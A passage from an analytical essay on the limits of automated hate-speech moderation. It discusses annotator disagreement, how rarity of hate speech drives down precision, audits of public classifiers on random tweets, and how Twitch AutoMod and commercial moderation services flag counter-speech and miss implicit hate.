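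Such posts can make up a large part of a dataset. Bazaid and Zubiaga had each of 6,731 comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic labeled by three native speakers of the relevant dialect, who disagreed on 34.1% of them. The researchers then tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, and two Arabic models trained on these labels. The three models' error rates were 30–45% on the contested comments and 9–23% on the unanimous ones. The dataset covers only sexism, so the proportions may differ for other kinds of hate.

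The annotators seem to have split because they had different ideas of where sexism begins, not because they were careless. Every annotator scored at least 95% on hidden comments with clear answers, yet one of the Moroccan annotators labelled 33% of comments sexist while another labelled 55%. Since each split has one dissenter, the average annotator matched the majority label on about 89% of comments, even with their own vote counting towards it. If a model scored much higher than that, it would be hard to tell whether it had become better at recognising sexism or just better at predicting these particular annotators. Disagreement between annotators doesn't explain the errors on unanimous comments.

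None of the models could reliably predict which comments would divide the annotators, so a platform that wanted to send contested posts to human reviewers would struggle to identify them.

### Writing clearer rules

A defender of automation could reply that most of these losses are avoidable. Platforms could write clearer rules, recruit more varied annotators and show them the conversation. The evidence is strongest for clearer rules, and the best of it comes from Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They distinguish descriptive annotation, which records annotators' own views, from prescriptive annotation, which asks everyone to apply one reading of the rule. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets:

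| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines accounted for nearly all the increase in agreement. When people had only a short definition, they agreed with each other no more than when they gave their personal opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts.

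A platform needs prescriptive labels to enforce its own policy, while descriptive labels are more useful for studying how opinion varies, for example between countries. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets follow neither approach properly because their creators never decided how to handle subjectivity. Later Twitter studies have been more deliberate. Tonneau and colleagues repeated practice rounds for *HATEDAY* until their annotators reached an alpha of 0.7, and *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) turned the platform's own policy into a coding scheme.

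However, detailed guidelines don't guarantee a kappa of 0.78. Bazaid and Zubiaga described eight types of sexism to their annotators, with examples and pairs of similar comments that should be labelled differently, but got a kappa of 0.53. Guidelines also have gaps, even when they're long. A whistleblower shared 300 pages of instructions for Facebook's moderators in 2021, and presumably those didn't anticipate everything.

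Annotators can also agree and be wrong. If the guidelines don't cover quotation, 20 well-trained annotators could all label the woman's reply as hate speech. An advantage of the prescriptive approach is that the guidelines are written down, so if the platform publishes them, someone can find the omission and object.

### Recruiting more varied annotators

*Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) describes an early test of how annotators shape a model. The test used 100,000 Wikipedia comments from the project that had helped produce Perspective. Ten online workers had rated each comment on a five-point scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". About 56% of the workers were men and 29% were women, and the rest gave another answer or none.

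Binns and colleagues built 30 training sets from these ratings, ten using only men's, ten only women's and ten a balanced mix, and trained a simple classifier on each. Women agreed with one another slightly less than men did (an alpha of 0.468 against 0.494) and on average rated comments as slightly less toxic. The single-gender classifiers caught 46–47% of toxic comments when tested against men's ratings and 42–43% when tested against women's.

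These numbers only weakly support the title's suggestion that a classifier inherits its trainers' norms. Classifiers trained on men's ratings and those trained on women's differed by about one percentage point on either test. It mattered more whose judgement counted as correct. The paper describes this gap as extra false positives against women's judgements, but that doesn't fit its results. The classifiers were about equally good at leaving harmless comments alone, but they missed more of the comments that women considered toxic. The balanced training sets produced higher recall on every test, which is modest support for mixing annotators. Binns and colleagues chose to study gender mainly because the data allowed it, and they warn against drawing general conclusions about gender and offence.

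Other characteristics of annotators may matter more. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites one experiment in which models' performance differed significantly depending on their annotators' first language, age and education, and another in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did. Unfamiliarity with a dialect can also affect the labels. But recruiting one member of the targeted group does not establish what the whole group thinks, because, as the paper points out, its members can see the same words differently.

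Majority voting also limits the benefit of recruiting varied annotators. If the platform adds a Belgian to the panel and she recognises the quotation, the other two can still outvote her. Her view then affects what the classifier learns only if the platform keeps her label in the training data.

A soft label keeps the disagreement among annotators by recording the share of votes. The woman's reply would get 0.67 instead of 1. Since the example model had scored it at 0.88, training would now lower the weights instead of raising them. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that soft labels mostly brought their trained models closer to the annotators on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The models were not clearly better or worse at matching the majority.

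Another method is to train a model to predict each annotator's labels separately. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and found that predictions were worse for people who often disagreed with the others. Having more labels from a person did not significantly help. So an annotator who recognises a quotation when others miss it may be among those the models predict worst. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset builders who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement, which would mean returning to the prescriptive approach. Even if a model predicted every vote perfectly, someone would still have to decide how much a dissenting vote should count when the platform keeps or removes a post.

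### Adding the conversation

The friend's question would probably be enough context for the woman's reply. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), annotators labelled comments with and without the comment that came before. When they could see the preceding comment, they changed 34.2% of their hate labels to neutral and another 8.4% to counter-hate, meaning speech that opposes hate. They also changed 18.7% of their counter-hate labels to hate.

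Most other studies found smaller effects, and they don't agree on the direction. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), the previous post usually didn't change how toxic a comment seemed, and when it did, it mostly made the comment seem less toxic. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) also found that context mostly made comments seem less toxic, but it cites an earlier test in which context changed 5% of 250 labels, mostly to toxic. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), context made posts about Muslims, women and Black people more likely to be labelled toxic, and posts about other groups less likely.

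The choice of posts probably explains some of this. The 2022 study used pairs of comments in which one contained a hate word, and those are the exchanges where people are most likely to be quoting or answering abuse. Context may change few labels across a whole platform but still matter greatly to the people whose posts are most at risk of wrongful removal.

Giving the classifier the same context is harder. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a study in which the share of posts that annotators labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10% once they could see the conversation. But when the researchers added the relevant earlier posts to the classifier's input, its performance got worse. A later method that processes the post and its context separately before combining them generally did better than joining the text. Too much context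 can be a problem for people too. In preliminary tests for *Toxicity Detection* (2020), workers who saw more of the preceding comments tended to ignore them all.

*Take the Power Back* (Luther, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) still describes how to build the necessary context into automated detection as an open question. Some of that context isn't in the thread. The woman's friends know that she is Belgian, and a stranger who posted the same four words might mean them. A platform could ask users for their nationality, religion and sexual orientation so that its classifier could tell the difference, but many of the people it was trying to protect would have good reason not to answer.

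## Why a score cannot separate hate from the rest

Suppose a platform solved most of these problems. Its annotators recognised quotations, and its classifier could use the whole thread and caught 90% of hate speech while wrongly flagging only 1% of other posts. No public classifier that researchers have tested on random tweets comes close to that. Hate speech is so rare that if the platform deleted everything this classifier flagged, about four in five deletions would still be mistakes.

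### What rarity does to precision

Precision depends on recall (r) and on two other quantities. Prevalence (p) is the share of all posts that are hate speech, and the false-positive rate (f) is the share of all other posts that the classifier flags by mistake. The classifier therefore flags a share pr of all posts correctly and a share (1 − p)f wrongly, which gives:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

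*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a 2026 audit of Twitter (now X), puts the prevalence of hate speech at 0.29%. At that rate, a million posts would contain 2,900 hateful ones and 997,100 others. A classifier that flagged 90% of the hateful posts and 1% of the others would flag 2,610 hateful posts and about 9,971 others. Only 2,610 of the 12,581 flagged posts would be hate speech, a precision of about 21%.

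A false-positive rate of 1% produces many mistakes because it applies to posts that outnumber the hateful ones by more than 340 to one. To reach 90% precision while catching as much hate speech, the platform could wrongly flag only 290 posts per million. That requires a false-positive rate near 0.03%, or about one in every 3,400 posts that are not hateful. Even a rate of 0.1% would give a precision of only 72%.

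People would also find 0.03% hard to achieve. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet in *HATEDAY* as hateful, offensive or neutral, and Tonneau and colleagues report that one annotator disagreed with the other two on 6.4% of tweets. The average annotator therefore disagreed with the majority on about 2% of tweets, some 70 times the rate the platform needs. The comparison is rough because most of those disagreements were probably about whether a tweet was offensive or neutral.

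The formula also shows why a classifier can look excellent in a laboratory. If half the posts in a test set are hateful, the same classifier has a precision of 99%, with no change in its recall or false-positive rate. In the audit, prevalence ranged from 0.11% of Portuguese tweets to 0.60% of French ones. With the same recall and false-positive rate in both languages, precision would be 9% in Portuguese and 35% in French, so a platform that judged its classifier on French posts would greatly overestimate its precision in Portuguese.

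By the audit's figures, users posted roughly 98 million original tweets in its eight languages in one day, about 225,000 of them hateful. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag nearly a million tweets a day.

### Raising the threshold

A platform can reduce these mistakes by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more hate speech. How much more depends on how much the scores of hateful posts and other posts overlap. The table below starts with the same classifier and a million posts, and assumes that the two sets of scores form bell curves of equal width.

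| Threshold | Hateful posts flagged (of 2,900) | Other posts flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,610 | 9,970 | 90% | 21% |
| Higher | 2,110 | 1,350 | 73% | 61% |
| Higher still | 1,460 | 160 | 50% | 90% |
| Highest | 1,010 | 30 | 35% | 97% |

In this example, the platform can have 90% precision if it leaves half the hate speech online, or 73% recall if it accepts that about two in five removals will be wrong. People might disagree about which is better. No threshold gives both high precision and high recall. The platform needs a classifier whose scores for hate speech and legitimate speech overlap less.

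### Testing classifiers on an ordinary day

The trade-off is much worse for real classifiers than it is in the table. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau and colleagues started with all of the about 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. They removed retweets, then drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and each of four countries where English dominates on Twitter (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Hate was about as rare in the resulting 240,000 tweets as it was on the platform.

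They then ran up to five of the most popular freely available classifiers for each language or country, along with Perspective's score for attacks on identity and two small language models. For comparison, they tested the same models on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, a set of functional tests that each target a known difficulty in detecting hate speech.

Their measure was average precision, which summarises a classifier's performance across all thresholds. Posts are sorted by score, highest first, and precision is calculated at each hateful post, counting only the posts down to that point. Average precision is the mean of those figures. If a list of ten posts has hateful ones in first, fourth and tenth place, the precision at those points is 100%, 50% and 30%, so the average precision is 60%. A perfect ranking scores 100%. A random ranking of a large sample scores about the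 same as the prevalence of hateful posts, which is less than 1% on Twitter. The invented classifier in the table would score about 75%.

The models' average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on the academic datasets and 87.2% on the functional tests. The 9.4% is a mean across every model, language and country, so the weakest models lower it. Picking the best model for each language and country would raise the mean to about 20%. Even the highest single result, Perspective's 42.9% on Indian tweets, is far below the invented classifier's 75%.

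As in the earlier Nigerian study, classifiers score lower on random tweets than on academic data partly because hate is rare among random tweets. But the size of the drop varies so much that nobody could estimate real performance by applying a standard correction to the academic result. The best freely available Indonesian classifier fell from 90.2% on academic data to 3.5% on random tweets, while Perspective's score in French fell only from 40.1% to 37.7%.

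Tonneau and colleagues had found an even steeper drop in Nigeria. A model trained on American posts scored 84.2% on held-out posts from its own dataset but 0.6% on random Nigerian tweets.

Average precision may not show whether a classifier's errors are mainly false alarms or missed hate, so *HATEDAY* also examined precision and recall separately. No threshold gave the best model more than 50% on both measures for any language or country. The highest F1 score was 47%, for India. On a platform using these models, most removals would have been wrong, most hate speech would have stayed up, or both.

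Results were generally worse outside Europe. The best models averaged 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Perspective did not support Turkish, so the Turkish result is a little unfair to it, but it still beat the Turkish classifier. The score for English, by far the most researched language, was only 10.1%.

### Insults that look like hate

The false-positive rate in the formula is an average over very different posts. A classifier almost never mistakes a photo caption or a football score for hate speech, but it often makes that mistake with insults. The insult about parking like a drunk toddler, for example, resembles many hateful posts in tone and vocabulary.

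Offensive but non-hateful posts are also much more common than hate speech. In *HATEDAY*, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and by 19 to 1 in Portuguese. A classifier that never flagged a neutral post, caught 90% of hateful posts and flagged only 10% of offensive ones would have a precision of 78% in French but 32% in Portuguese, because for every 90 hateful posts it caught in Portuguese, it would also flag 190 offensive ones.

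Raising the threshold does not reliably remove these mistakes, because classifiers give some insults their highest scores. In each sample, Tonneau and colleagues examined the 50 tweets that the best model rated most hateful. On average, 32% of them were offensive but not hateful. In the Arabic, English, Portuguese, American and Kenyan samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones among these 50.

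The 2026 audit found much the same, with offensive tweets making up 38% of the top 0.5% by score, or 150 tweets. But the sample of 30,000 random English tweets contained only 58 hateful ones, so even a perfect classifier would have had to fill the other 92 places with something else. The English *HATEDAY* result is stronger evidence against the classifiers, because that sample had enough hateful tweets to fill all 50 places.

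Some of these insults would also break a rule on harassment. But a user whose joke about parking is removed as hate speech still gets the wrong explanation, and perhaps a harsher penalty. Other false alarms came from tweets that quoted hate without endorsing it, as the Belgian woman did.

### Learning about the wrong targets

Tonneau and colleagues found no sign that classifiers do better in languages with more labelled examples. Researchers had labelled about 590,000 posts in English and 18,000 in French, yet the best model's average precision was 10.1% in English and 37.7% in French. Across the 12 languages and countries, the correlation between the amount of labelled data and performance was negative (−0.47) but not statistically significant.

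Performance seemed to depend on whether the research covered the groups people actually attacked. For each language or country, the team compared the share of hate-speech datasets that covered each kind of target, such as religion, gender or politics, with the share of hateful tweets aimed at it. The closer the match, the better the best classifier performed, with a correlation of 0.76. The largest mismatch was in political hate, which was more common on Twitter than in the datasets for two thirds of the languages and countries.

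This makes sense, because a model trained on many attacks on religious groups and few on political ones is less likely to recognise "Greens are vermin". But the correlation rests on only 12 points, and the simple comparison doesn't adjust for prevalence, which raises average precision by itself. India had the most hate (1.7% of tweets) and the best result, while Kenya had the least (0.2%) and one of the worst. Hate was nearly as rare in Nigeria as in Kenya, but a classifier built for Nigerian Twitter still scored 30.9%, against 8.6% for Perspective.

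Better coverage is therefore worth pursuing, and it may be cheaper than labelling ever more posts. But it would not make hate speech more common, and the targets can change with the news.

### A larger sample and a narrower definition

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, which Tonneau also led, enlarged the samples to 540,000 annotated tweets. For each of the same languages and countries, the audit used 30,000 random tweets and another 15,000 sampled with probability proportional to their early likes, replies and shares. The researchers tested the classifiers on the random tweets because the popular ones would have distorted the estimate of how often hate occurs.

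Again, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall. Perspective had the best average precision in all eight languages. Its scores ranged from 2% in Turkish to 31% in French, with a mean of about 15% and 11% in English.

Both studies sampled the same day, but *HATEDAY* put the average prevalence of hate at 0.7% and the audit put it at 0.29%, partly because they counted different things. *HATEDAY* included attacks on political groups, so its examples of hate include the tweet about the Greens. The audit followed Twitter's policy at the time and counted attacks over race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation, but not politics.

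The German figures support this explanation. In *HATEDAY*, 1.0% of German tweets were hateful, and 66% of that hate was political. Without the political hate, the share falls to about 0.34%, fairly close to the audit's 0.25%.

Politics alone cannot explain why prevalence in India fell from 1.7% to about 0.56%. Religious hate made up 41% of the Indian total in *HATEDAY*, or about 0.7% of tweets, which is more than the later figure for all hate. Both definitions include religion, so the labels must also have changed in some other way. One possible reason is that the audit's lead researcher checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful and corrected labels that did not fit the policy. The two averages also cover different samples, since the 0.7% average includes the four countries and the 0.29% average covers only the languages.

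A company can raise its classifier's reported precision by widening its definition of hate, without improving the software. If including political hate brought prevalence to 0.7%, the invented classifier's precision would be 39% instead of 21%, provided it recognised political hate as well as other kinds.

The audit also tested GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI released long after the tweets were posted. It had high recall but very low precision. The researchers asked it for a plain yes or no, so they had no score threshold to raise to reduce false alarms. Their instructions may have contributed to the false alarms, because they told the model to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, along with attacks over age, caste, disability and serious disease, while the annotators worked from the narrower policy. The test covers one model with one prompt, and better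 instructions might produce a better balance between recall and precision.

### Good at ranking, poor at deciding

In the audit, the classifiers gave about half of the hateful tweets scores in the top 3.2%. That is impressive for such rare posts, and it makes the scores useful for triage.

The score is far too imprecise for automatic removal. In the example of a million posts, the top 3.2% is 32,000 posts, which include 1,450 hateful ones, half of the total. A platform that deleted all 32,000 would delete about 21 other posts for every hateful one, a precision of 4.5%. The group does contain about 16 times as much hate as a random sample of the same size, so a reviewer would waste much less time reading it than reading posts at random.

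At its third threshold, the invented classifier also caught half of the hate speech, but it wrongly flagged only 160 posts, while the public classifiers would wrongly flag about 30,550. Both kinds of classifier can score most hateful posts above most ordinary ones. But with nearly a million ordinary posts, even a small fraction that score too high will far outnumber the hateful ones.

### How far the results reach

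The two studies draw on the same day of tweets, share a lead researcher and overlap in their annotations, so they do not independently confirm each other. That day was in 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter, and a different news day could bring different targets and a different amount of hate. Both studies also leave out images, audio and video, which people also use to spread hate.

Hate is so rare that researchers can label hundreds of thousands of tweets and still find few hateful ones. The Kenyan part of *HATEDAY* contained only 31. The 95% confidence interval for Perspective on Nigerian tweets ran from about 2% to 15%. The local Nigerian classifier scored 30.9% in *HATEDAY* and was also tested in the audit, yet the best Nigerian result in the audit was Perspective's 5%. The narrower definition may explain some of this gap, but nobody should rely on either number when the audit's random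 sample contained only 51 hateful Nigerian tweets.

A more serious limit is that both studies tested public models, while the platforms use their own. A platform can also use information that the researchers lacked, such as the conversation, the user's history, the network of accounts around a post and reports from other users. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this helps, but the Nigerian study gives some idea of how much adapting a model can help. Tonneau and colleagues trained a model further on Nigerian tweets and then on local examples of hate, and it reached 34% average precision on random tweets, compared with 4.3% for Perspective.

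An eightfold improvement is a good reason not to assume that Meta's or X's classifiers are as weak as the public ones, since a platform has far more data than the Nigerian team had. But at 34%, a platform would still wrongly remove many posts or leave a lot of hate speech online. A platform that had done much better could show this by testing its classifier on a random sample and publishing the result.

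### Removing only the most confident cases

Platforms could reasonably object that they don't delete everything in the top 3.2%, since they can reserve automatic removal for posts with extremely high scores and do something milder, or nothing, with the rest. This is the best defence of full automation, because platforms would be accepting low recall in exchange for high precision.

Facebook has used a system of this kind for comments. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied a classifier that helped enforce the company's rule on violence and incitement. If a comment scored above one threshold, Facebook hid it from people unless they chose to display all comments. If it scored above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the author. Other systems could leave a comment untouched despite its score, or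 remove one with a lower score.

The researchers, one of whom worked at Meta, used these thresholds to estimate the effects of moderation. A comment just above the deletion threshold is much like one just below it, so any later differences are probably due to the deletion. They studied 412 million public comments that American adults wrote in English between June and August 2022. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion reduced later rule-breaking, even by other people. People whose comments were deleted also broke fewer rules afterwards, and gradually returned to commenting about as often as before. Hiding a comment had little effect.

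This is evidence that automatic deletion can change behaviour, but it is little help in judging accuracy. The study covers violence and incitement, not hate speech, and it doesn't report how many deletions were correct. It measures rule-breaking by counting later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so it is hard to tell people who stopped making threats from people who learned to avoid words that triggered the software. If the Belgian woman lost her post and never mentioned the insult again, a similar study of hate speech would count her silence as better behaviour.

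The method can also lead to different outcomes for comments that the classifier barely distinguishes. If the threshold is 0.95, Facebook deletes a comment scoring 0.951 but only hides one scoring 0.949.

A score of 0.95 need not mean a 95% chance that a post is hateful, so it is easy to underestimate how high a threshold has to be. Suppose a classifier learned from a dataset in which one post in three was hateful, and that 95% of the posts scoring 0.95 in that dataset were hate speech. The odds of hate were 1 to 2 across the whole dataset and 19 to 1 among the posts scoring 0.95, so that score multiplied the odds by 38. On a platform where 0.29% of posts are hateful, the odds start at about 1 to 344. Multiplying them by 38 gives about 1 to 9, or a 10% chance that the post is hateful. For a 95% chance, the score would have to be about 0.9997.

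A platform can correct for this by checking a random sample of posts at each score and setting its threshold accordingly. This changes how the platform interprets each score, but not how the classifier ranks the posts. If the classifier gives insults and quotations its highest scores, there may be no threshold at which automatic removal is accurate and still catches enough hate speech to be useful.

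In the audit, the researchers also searched the full day of tweets for nine phrases that openly called for killing members of a protected group, such as "death to Jews" in three languages. Only five of the 90 matches were real violent hate, so if software had deleted every match, 85 deletions would have been wrong.

The search tested a list of phrases, not a classifier, and a model that considers the whole sentence should do better. The researchers were checking whether Twitter had removed such posts in the roughly ten minutes before they collected the data. If it had already deleted most of the real threats, an unusually large share of the remaining matches would be innocent. Still, a phrase that seems unambiguous is clearly not enough to justify deleting a post.

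### The error rates platforms publish

Platforms could measure how accurate their automatic removals are, but publish very little about it. Meta's 91% precision figure for Facebook does not separate automatic removals of hate speech from other removals.

Even if those removals are accurate, they may catch little of the hate. Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021, according to leaked documents that the audit cites. That figure is old and includes non-automatic removals, but it is roughly what one would expect from a company that acted only when it was very sure.

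More recent evidence that acting on fewer posts leaves more hate online is weaker. *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta had begun relying more on user reports that year, and hateful comments would be expected to rise if a platform acted on fewer posts. But looser rules could also produce a rise, and Meta denies that its changes fuelled antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

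It is also unclear how small the set of confident cases is. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI already did half of Meta's content review by June 2026, and that the company expected that share to grow by the end of the year. That half could still be easy decisions, such as obvious spam. But if the share keeps growing, the AI will have to take on harder cases, unless the classifiers improve enough to make those cases easy.

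In a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta said its newest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations. If true, this is real progress, because precision and recall would both have risen, which no change of threshold can achieve. But both numbers are relative to human performance. With 13% fewer mistakes, the share of removals that were wrong would fall from 10% to about 9%, or from 40% to about 35%, depending on how often human reviewers were wrong. Meta gave no error rate for the reviewers and no separate result for hate speech.

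## Which hate is missed and which legitimate speech is removed

Even an accurate error rate for hate speech would not show which posts a classifier gets wrong. Classifiers often miss hateful posts that contain no obviously hateful words and flag harmless posts that contain them. Both errors occur when a classifier relies too much on particular words as evidence of hate and too little on the rest of the sentence.

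The invented classifier that scored the Belgian woman's reply shows how this happens. It starts every post at −3 and adds 0.8 for "Belgians" and 4.5 for "cockroaches". Suppose her landlord is more careful in public and writes, "Belgians are charming, but no country should let them vote." If every other word has a weight of zero, his post totals −2.2 and scores 0.10. Her original complaint about him totals 2.3 and scores 0.91, and "Our kitchen has cockroaches" scores 0.82. A threshold low enough to flag the landlord's post would also flag her complaint, the kitchen post and every other post that mentions Belgians.

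Real classifiers take account of word order and are less crude than this, but their training data can push them in the same direction. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) looked at sentences in HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, that contained neutral words for minority groups. Annotators had labelled 85% of them hate speech. A model trained on such data can do well by treating the name of a minority as a sign of hate speech.

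In *Does algorithmic content moderation promote democratic discourse?*, Oh and Downey (2025) use Perspective to criticise the assumption that democratic conversation has to be civil. They distinguish incivility from intolerance. The landlord's post is intolerant even though its language is civil. If his tenant called him a disgusting bigot, she would be uncivil but would not be attacking anyone for a protected characteristic.

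### Twitch's chat filter

The clearest test of this reliance on words comes from Twitch, a live-streaming platform where viewers chat in text beside the video. Its AutoMod tool holds back messages, and each streamer chooses which categories it filters and how strictly. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested Twitch because the researchers could open private channels where nobody else would see the abuse. Their bots sent over 107,000 comments from four research datasets, with every filter against discrimination at its strictest setting.

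AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages and wrongly blocked 16% of the harmless ones. It did worst on two datasets of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation instead of slurs, catching only 6–7%. In a collection of real comments, it caught 19% of those that every annotator had found offensive. Shukla and colleagues used a language model to look for swear words in the messages AutoMod had missed, and about 90% had none.

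They then took 110 of the missed messages, checked that none contained a slur, and replaced the ordinary name of the targeted group with a slur for it. With only that change, AutoMod blocked all 110. It was right to block them, but they were already hateful without the slur.

To test how often AutoMod blocks legitimate speech, the researchers chose 20 sensitive words and phrases, none of them slurs, and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences using them, such as educational or supportive statements. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Twitch's own guidelines allow some otherwise forbidden words when someone clearly uses them in an empowering way.

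These percentages don't apply to ordinary chat, because the researchers picked the phrases for being sensitive. On the two implicit datasets, AutoMod wrongly blocked only 2–3% of harmless messages. The test does show that context made very little difference once a sensitive phrase was present. Context from other messages made no difference either. AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages sent on their own, and the same 35 when the researchers mixed them with 100 harmless ones. (A random mixture is not much of a conversation, so a real exchange would be a better test.)

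Streamers can't fix much of this by changing the settings, since going beyond the lowest level of filtering improved performance by only about 1%. People who try to evade filters like this can often succeed, so AutoMod probably catches even less of what determined abusers write. The audit covered only English text.

### Commercial moderation services

Websites that can't build their own classifier can send users' posts to a commercial service, which returns scores. Hartmann and colleagues tested five such services in 2024 with over five million queries. The table compares the services' results on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of implicit hate, and HateXplain, which contains short, explicit posts written by people.

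| Service | Implicit: hate missed | Implicit: harmless posts flagged | Explicit: hate missed | Explicit: harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% | 7% | 20% | 44% |
| Google | 36% | 39% | 4% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 16% | 10% | 61% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 6% | 9% | 41% |
| Perspective | 75% | 1% | 21% | 42% |

Every service missed more hate in the implicit dataset and flagged more harmless posts in the explicit one, as one would expect from software that relies on explicit words. (OpenAI's 33% looks like a misprint, because Hartmann and colleagues also give its accuracy on that dataset as 70%, which would mean it missed about 54%.) Some services did much better on longer comments. On a dataset of explicit comments averaging 48 words, Amazon missed 8% of the hate and wrongly flagged 8% of the rest.

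The researchers measured the effect of single words by swapping the name of a minority for that of the corresponding majority in otherwise identical sentences. "Gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. With thresholds of 0.70 and 0.95, an increase that large could move a post from being left up to being deleted. The effect varied by group, and terms for Latinos mostly scored slightly lower than terms for white people. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall.

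Google's service had the most extreme result. The researchers gave it 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, and it flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) describes a similar audit of five services, three of which Hartmann and colleagues also tested. It also found that the services were more likely to suppress speech related to identity. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven moderation systems and found large inconsistencies on identical hateful sentences, especially between target groups, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. How well a website protects a particular group may therefore depend on which moderation service it buys.

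Hartmann and colleagues also read 928 of the false alarms and 1,086 of the misses. The most common false alarms were mostly factual statements about a group or neutral sentences that named one. Counter-speech, meaning speech that answers or condemns hate, made up 6–9% of each service's false alarms. That share depends partly on how much counter-speech the datasets contained, so it isn't the rate at which the services flag counter-speech. The two readers thought that between 2% and 13% of the false alarms, depending on the service, were hateful after all.

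About a quarter of the misses were implicit hate. Some contained positive words such as "lucky", "brave" or "health", which lowered the score. Others referred to the target by an unusual name that the service apparently didn't recognise.

Large platforms miss the same kind of post. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech* describes an Instagram meme that used the *SpongeBob SquarePants* character Squidward to present false claims about the Holocaust. Users reported it six times, and four times Meta's systems either found no violation or closed the case automatically. Some of the failure was therefore due to how Meta handled reports. During the pandemic, it had begun closing some cases automatically to reduce its reviewers' workload.

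### Quoting hate in order to answer it

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. The landlord used "cockroaches" to insult Belgians, while his tenant mentioned the word to report what he had said. People who argue against hate often have to mention hateful words, and a classifier that relies on those words may label their posts as hate speech too.

The Forward reports that Meta mistakenly removed an Instagram post as hate speech. The post combined an interview in which the rapper Ye made antisemitic comments with a video of a reporter condemning them and describing a family link to Holocaust victims. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, said that both people and software make this error too often.

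*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on hateful statements and replies that experts had written to them. A good classifier would flag every hateful statement and none of the replies. Perspective's score for attacks on identity flagged 21% of the replies and missed 33% of the hateful statements. GPT-4, then one of the best language models, flagged 9% of the replies and missed 20% of the hateful statements. The sample was small, so the true share of replies that Perspective flags could plausibly be between 14% and 29%.

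Perspective's separate insult score wrongly flagged only 4% of the replies, but it missed 61% of the hate. A platform that used this score would protect counter-speech mainly because it would flag very little content of any kind.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of replies defending Jewish people, 5% of those defending Muslims and about 1% of those defending women or migrants. All the replies opposed hate, so these differences are hard to justify.

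GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of the replies that contained quotation marks and 7% of those that did not, even though quotation marks show that the words belong to someone else. The 29% appears to be two replies out of only seven, so it is weak evidence by itself. But Gligorić and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested GPT-4 on replies to misinformation. They suspect that people use quotation marks for the most severe language, to distance themselves from it.

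The most encouraging result came when the researchers added a definition and examples of the distinction between use and mention to GPT-4's instructions and told it to reason step by step. False alarms on counter-speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. GPT-4 could therefore make this distinction fairly well, but not reliably without the added instructions. The instructions might also let through people who disguise their own hate as quotation, and Gligorić and colleagues say platforms would need to test them further.

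### Talking about experiences of racism

On one neighbourhood-based social network, five widely used moderation algorithms, including some recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. People who write such posts may not want to debate anyone, and may not say outright that racism is wrong. Other users also disproportionately flagged these posts, so having a person review every flag would not necessarily remove the bias.

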